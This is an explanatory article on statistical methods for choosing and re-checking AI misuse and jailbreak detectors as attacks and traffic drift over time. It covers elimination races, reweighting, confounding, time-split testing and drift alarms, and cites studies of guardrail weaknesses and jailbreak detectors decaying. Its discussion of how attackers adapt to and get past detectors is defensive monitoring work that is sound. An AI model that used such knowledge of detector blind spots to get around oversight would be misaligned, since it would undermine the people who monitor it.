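The race should leave finalists that work in different ways, since three versions of A would probably share its weakness to type y. The expert tests are also more useful before the final choice. If only A remains when they are held, the experts can show that it is weak, but the developer has nothing to compare it with.

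Real attackers will continue after the experts run out of time, so a finalist that survives the experts' tests may still fail later. The developer can keep one or two other finalists as backups and run them on new attacks as these appear. The scores will overstate how robust the backups are, because attackers will have designed those attacks for the detector in use. The developer should therefore have experts attack a backup too before switching to it.

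## What happens when ordinary traffic changes?

Even without an attacker, a race can lead to a poor choice of model because ordinary traffic changes. New users arrive, a product launches in another language, students go on holiday, and people start using models for tasks that hardly existed when the tester collected the items. Unlike an adaptive attacker's moves, these changes do not depend on which candidate the developer deploys, so the tester can measure them and often correct for them.

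Suppose two misuse detectors have the same false positive rate. One kind of misuse takes place in ordinary chats, and the other involves agents.

| Detector | Chat misuse caught | Agent misuse caught | All misuse, 10% from agents | All misuse, 40% from agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 60% | 87% | 78% |
| B | 84% | 80% | 83.6% | 82.4% |

If *a* is the share of harmful cases that involve agents, A catches 90 − 30*a* percent of all cases and B catches 84 − 4*a* percent. The two are equal when *a* is 6/26, or about 23%. A race held while the share is 10% will tend to choose A. Once the share passes 23%, B catches more cases, even though neither detector has changed.

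### Reweighting by category

The tester can predict how the detectors will do on a new mix by measuring recall separately for each category. If $r_c$ is a detector's recall on category c and $w_c$ is that category's share of future harmful cases, the predicted recall is

$$\sum_c w_c\, r_c$$

With shares of 60% and 40%, this gives the last column of the table, even if only 10% of the test cases involved agents.

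The prediction is less precise when the growing category was rare in the test. Suppose the test has 900 chat cases and 100 agent cases, and the detectors' errors are independent. B's predicted lead of 4.4 points on the new mix then has a standard error of 2.7 points, so it isn't statistically significant. With 600 chat cases and 400 agent cases, the standard error is 1.7 points, and the lead is significant. A tester who expects agent traffic to grow should include more agent cases from the start.

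Races make this problem worse because dropped candidates have run on fewer cases. If a race with 10% agent cases drops B after 200 cases, B has run on only about 20 agent cases, and its measured recall on those has a standard error of nine points. The tester can avoid this by choosing which future mix to plan for before the race and drawing cases in those proportions.

Reweighting also assumes that each detector's recall within a category stays the same. This assumption fails if agent misuse shifts from writing malicious code to operating a web browser and one detector is weaker on browsing. It also fails if the developer changes the rules about what counts as misuse, because the old labels are then wrong. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) describes a way to adapt a safety classifier to the rules of the company that uses it. The method uses the classifier's internal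 state to estimate the chance that each decision breaks those rules, then corrects the decisions most likely to be wrong. It caught up to 81% of the unsafe content that a classifier had missed. A tester who uses such corrections should race the corrected versions on items labelled under the new rules.

### Requests that the test did not contain

Reweighting the test items can't account for a kind of request that the test lacks. Suppose voice requests come to make up 20% of harmful cases, the tester has no voice items, and the other 80% keep the old mix of chat and agent cases. A's overall recall could then range from 69.6% to 89.6%, depending on whether it catches none or all of the voice cases, and B's could range from 66.9% to 86.9%. A could be anywhere from 23 points better than B to 17 points worse, and adding more chat and agent items wouldn't narrow that range.

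Models can score much lower on unfamiliar requests. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared ten safeguard models. One of them, Qwen3Guard-8B, was right on 85.3% of the full test set but only 33.8% of new prompts that did not come from public datasets. The paper suggests that the model may have been fitted too closely to public test sets or trained on some of their prompts. If so, its score on the full set overstated its accuracy. The best model also depended on the measure, so a developer who chose by the score on the full set could have picked one that did poorly on new prompts.

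The tester has to collect some items of the new kind, but a small sample may be enough to reveal a large difference. About 80 cases give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 20 points, like the one between A and B on agent misuse, at the 5% significance level.

### Candidates tested in different weeks

Running all survivors on the same items keeps the comparison between them fair when traffic changes, but not comparisons with candidates that the tester dropped earlier or added later. Suppose X catches 88% of the first week's harmful cases and Y catches 84%, so the tester drops Y. The second week's cases are harder, and X catches 72% of them. With equal numbers of cases each week, X's average is now 80%, below Y's 84%, although X did better in the only week both were tested.

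Statisticians call this *confounding*, because the week affects the scores and differs between the candidates. As with the translation systems, the tester can compare X and Y on the items they share, or use the additive difficulty model when the candidates' items only partly overlap.

Qin and Russo (2022), in *Adaptive Experimentation in the Presence of Exogenous Nonstationary Variation*, study confounding in live experiments, where each user sees only one candidate. They imagine the music service Spotify testing home page layouts for a week. People who open the app on Monday morning may behave differently from those who open it on Friday evening. If every layout has the same chance of being shown all week, its average result is an unbiased estimate of how it would have done if everyone had seen it. If the experimenter shows the leading layouts more often as the week goes on, the averages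 are no longer unbiased.

Their solution records the *context* of each test, such as the day or the user's country, and estimates each candidate's score in each context. It then averages these estimates, weighting each context by its known share of the population. In a week-long test, each day might count for one seventh. The method is a version of *Thompson sampling*, which picks each candidate with a probability equal to the current probability that it is the best. Here, "best" means best for the whole population, regardless of the day.

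Qin and Russo simulated a week with 100 users a day. Three methods ended with a nearly optimal choice: their own, equal testing, and a form of elimination that dropped a candidate when its probability of being the best for the population became very small. Ordinary Thompson sampling, which ignored the days, did poorly. So did a method that corrected for the days but always tested the candidate with the highest optimistic estimate, because it gathered too little information about the others. Elimination can therefore work with weekly patterns, but it needs to take them into account.

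A tester can't learn how two candidates will compare on other days by running more items on Monday. Suppose the gap between them varies independently from day to day, with a standard deviation of ten points. After Monday alone, the estimate of the week's average gap has a standard error of at least 9.3 points, however many items ran that day. The minimum falls to 2.4 points after five days, and this source of error disappears only after all seven. A race on live traffic with a weekly pattern should therefore run for at least a full week before the first elimination, unless a candidate is very far behind.

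The method assumes that the recorded contexts account for all the systematic change in scores, that the experimenter knows the future mix of contexts, and that the choice of candidate doesn't affect which contexts come next. The last assumption fails if attackers respond to the detector in use. For changes with no visible cause, Qin and Russo treat each moment as its own context and look for the candidate with the best average over the experiment. They acknowledge that this average measures only past performance, but argue that a candidate that did best for a couple of weeks will probably continue to do well.

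### Dropping candidates while scores drift

Elimination can also be safe if scores drift but the best candidate stays ahead on average. *Random Shuffling and Resets for the Non-stationary Stochastic Bandit Problem* (Allesiardo, Féraud and Maillard, 2016) gives an example in which a fixed testing order causes an error. One candidate's expected score alternates between 0.6 and 1, and another's between 0.4 and 0.8, so the first is always 0.2 better. If the tester can try only one candidate on each item and alternates between them, the first always runs when scores are low and the second when they are high. Their measured averages are then 0.6 and 0.8, and the tester eventually drops the better candidate.

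The remedy is to shuffle the order of the surviving candidates before each round. Each then runs about equally often on high-scoring and low-scoring items, and the averages approach 0.8 and 0.6. After τ rounds with K candidates at the start, the method drops any candidate whose average trails the leader's by at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\tau}\ln\frac{4K\tau^2}{\delta}}$$

where δ is the permitted chance of error. With two candidates and δ at 5%, an observed gap of 0.2 is enough after about 940 rounds. When every candidate can run on every item, as in an ordinary race, shuffling the candidates is unnecessary.

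The guarantee requires the best candidate's average lead over every rival, measured from the start of the race, to stay positive after the first few rounds. With ten candidates and δ at 5%, that means from about the sixth round onwards. The best candidate can do worse than a rival for a while, as long as its earlier lead is large enough to keep the average positive. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues object that this assumption excludes many of the hard cases, in which early scores are misleading. Their method, P1, doesn't need this assumption.

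Gradual growth in agent traffic can break the assumption too. Suppose the agent share climbs steadily from 10% at the start of January to 40% at the end of December, with the same number of harmful cases each month. Over the whole year, B catches 83% of them and A catches 82.5%. But A's average to date is higher until mid-November, so a race that runs all year could drop B long before then.

To handle changes in which candidate is best, Allesiardo and colleagues add random resets. At each step, the method has a small chance of erasing all the scores, bringing back every candidate and starting again. The best reset rate depends on how often the lead changes, which the tester has to know or guess. With ten candidates, a million requests and three changes of leader, their formula for limiting total losses gives a reset about every 6,300 requests. That is nearly 160 resets for three changes,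 because the resets can't be timed to match the changes.

### Detectors chosen on old data

Malware research shows how much the order of the data can matter. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) tested three classifiers on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. It scored them by F1, which combines recall with the share of flagged apps that are malicious. One experiment split all the apps at random into training and test sets. The other trained the classifiers on apps from 2014 and tested them month by month on apps from the next two years.

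| Classifier | Random splits | Trained on 2014, tested on 2015–16 |
|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.91 | 0.58 |
| MaMaDroid | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| Deep-learning classifier | Similar to DREBIN | 0.64 |

Random splits give inflated scores because malware comes in families of similar programs. A random split usually puts some members of each family in the training set, but new families appear once the classifier is in use. The ranking of the classifiers also changed over time. DREBIN did better than the deep-learning classifier in the first few months of 2015, but worse over the full two years. A developer who ran a race on the early months could have chosen DREBIN, which soon did worse than the deep-learning classifier.

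Drift doesn't always change how models rank. *AsmRAG* (2026) compared three malware detectors on programs from four successive periods between June 2023 and December 2024. Their F1 scores fell from 0.968 to 0.951, from 0.948 to 0.905, and from 0.932 to 0.898, but their ranking stayed the same throughout. Choosing on the first period alone would have picked the detector that stayed best, although all three scores from that period overstated later performance.

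Detectors that protect language models also get worse over time. For *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), Piet, Chow and colleagues collected 3,900 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers weren't adapting to the detector, so the increase came from jailbreaks changing in general. They based part of the timeline on website users' votes for jailbreaks, so it only approximates how often people used each one.

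They also retrained the detector every week on its own past decisions, without new human labels. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3%. The candidate in a race should then be the detector together with its retraining schedule, because a frozen copy may rank differently. Later checks are still needed, since the extended version of the malware study, *TESSERACT* (2024), found that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time.

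Retraining on past decisions works only when jailbreaks change gradually. For new kinds, Piet and colleagues built a second detector, which extracts the suspected jailbreak from a prompt, combines it with other harmful questions, and checks whether the model answers them. At a false positive rate of 1%, this detector missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, while the retrained detector missed 0.2%. A race that compared the two on overall recall would therefore drop the second detector, although it found some unfamiliar attacks that the retrained one missed.

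### A set of candidates that may still be the best

A tester who doesn't want to assume a stable leader can keep a set of candidates and update it as scores arrive. Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential model confidence sets*, provide such a method, based on e-processes. At each moment, the set contains every candidate that the evidence hasn't yet shown to be inferior. If $\mathcal{M}^*_t$ is the true set of best candidates at time t and $\widehat{\mathcal{M}}_t$ is the set the tester keeps, the guarantee is

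$$P\left(\mathcal{M}^*_t \subseteq \widehat{\mathcal{M}}_t \text{ for all } t\right) \ge 1-\alpha$$

With α at 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that the tester never leaves out a best candidate at any time.

This guarantee needs neither independent items nor a fixed distribution. Each score may depend on everything that came before, and the candidates may learn from earlier items. The version for average performance requires a known limit on the difference between two candidates' scores, which pass/fail scores always have. What the guarantee means depends on the definition of "best", and Arnold and colleagues consider three:

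- The strictest definition requires the best expected score on every item, given what came before.
- A looser one requires the best average of these expected scores at every moment since the start. A forecaster that is slightly worse than its rivals on Sundays can still qualify.
- The loosest requires only the best average up to the present, so the best candidate can change.

A tester can permanently drop candidates under either of the first two definitions. But if the lead changes during the test, there may be no candidate that meets them, and the guarantee then applies to none of the candidates. Under the third definition, there is always a best candidate, but the tester may have to bring back one that was dropped. In a study of wind forecasts, Arnold and colleagues found that some excluded methods later became competitive again.

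However, the set shrinks slowly. In one simulation with 49 forecasters and a 90% confidence level, an average of 8.4 remained after 1,000 observations. Only one was truly the best, and the method never excluded it. An older method, designed for a single test at the end, left fewer forecasters when the researchers applied it repeatedly, but it kept the best one in only about 80% of runs.

Even a correct statement about average performance so far can be a poor forecast. Another simulation had one forecaster with a constant error, one that steadily improved and one that steadily got worse. The improving forecaster had the smallest error from observation 256 onwards, but its average error did not become the smallest until observation 550. Between these points, the method could correctly keep the constant forecaster as the best so far, although the improving one was better on every new observation.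 In the detector example, B catches more new cases from early June, but A has the better average until mid-November. Counting only the last month's cases would reveal the change sooner, but each comparison would use less data.

### Checking the winner on later data

The most direct check is to choose the winner on older items and test it on newer ones. With a year of dated items, the tester could run the race on items from January to September and compare the winner with the other finalists on items from October to December. Items within the first period can still run in random order. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) explains that a random split and a split by time test different things, and that a claim about future performance needs a split by time. The harmful and harmless items should also come from the same dates. Otherwise, as Pendlebury and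 colleagues warn, a classifier may learn to recognize the period instead of the harm.

The drawback is that the newest items, which are probably the most relevant, aren't used to choose the model. The check also covers only changes that have already happened. If agent misuse starts to grow in January, a test on the previous autumn's data can't detect it.

### Keeping dropped candidates under observation

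In *shadow testing*, the developer runs a dropped candidate on current traffic without acting on its decisions. This can show that the candidate has become the best, but it uses up some of the evaluation budget that the race saved, and it requires labels. In the example with 40% agent cases, confirming B's overall lead takes about 1,260 labelled harmful cases if the detectors' errors are independent. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample would need about 12.6 million requests to include that many. Using only harmful cases that A flagged would require less labelling, but it would favour A.

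*Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that reduces the number of labels needed to choose a model. Every candidate model answers every prompt, and the method is more likely to request a label when the answers differ widely and the best model is still unclear. It needed up to 71.67% fewer labels than competing methods, but it doesn't reduce the cost of running the models. It also looks for the model with the best total over the whole stream, which may not be the best model for the latest prompts.

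Tracking the categories takes less work than repeating the overall comparison. About 490 chat cases and 80 agent cases are enough to establish that A is better on chat and B is better on agents. The developer can then track the share of harmful cases that involve agents and switch to B when it passes 23%. Occasional tests in each category are enough to check that B's recall hasn't changed.

A candidate that returns to the race must not keep its old average. The tester can run it on the items it missed, which restores complete blocks but takes extra evaluations. The tester can also start a new comparison in which all candidates begin with no scores. This discards data, but it is better when the old items no longer resemble current traffic.

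### When to hold another race

A developer can repeat the race on a fixed schedule or wait for a sign that traffic has changed. A single alarm for all traffic can miss important changes. In a test on online comments, *DriftGuard* (2026) used one monitor for the whole stream and another for harm directed at people's identity. Only the second monitor raised an alarm. Each important category should therefore have its own alarm.

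Some alarms take time or respond to the wrong kind of change. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested five kinds of change. When requests were paraphrased, the alarm took about 38 steps with one classifier and 67 with another. Another condition hid harmful passages in long harmless texts, but the software cut off each text after 1,000 characters. For 200 of the 300 texts, the classifiers received only the harmless part, so an alarm would have reflected a change in style rather than harm.

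An alarm also doesn't mean that the ranking has changed, since all the candidates may have become worse together. Sometimes the developer can repair the current detector instead of running another race. Sandoval and Topcu report that their method handled most episodes of drift without changing the underlying classifier, and needed retraining only for the rest. A short comparison between the current detector and one or two former finalists can show whether a full race is worthwhile.

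Frequent checks need a strict threshold, as they do in a race. If traffic hasn't changed, independent weekly checks at the 5% level have a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm in a year. At the 0.1% level, the chance is about 5%, but the checks will take longer to detect a real change.
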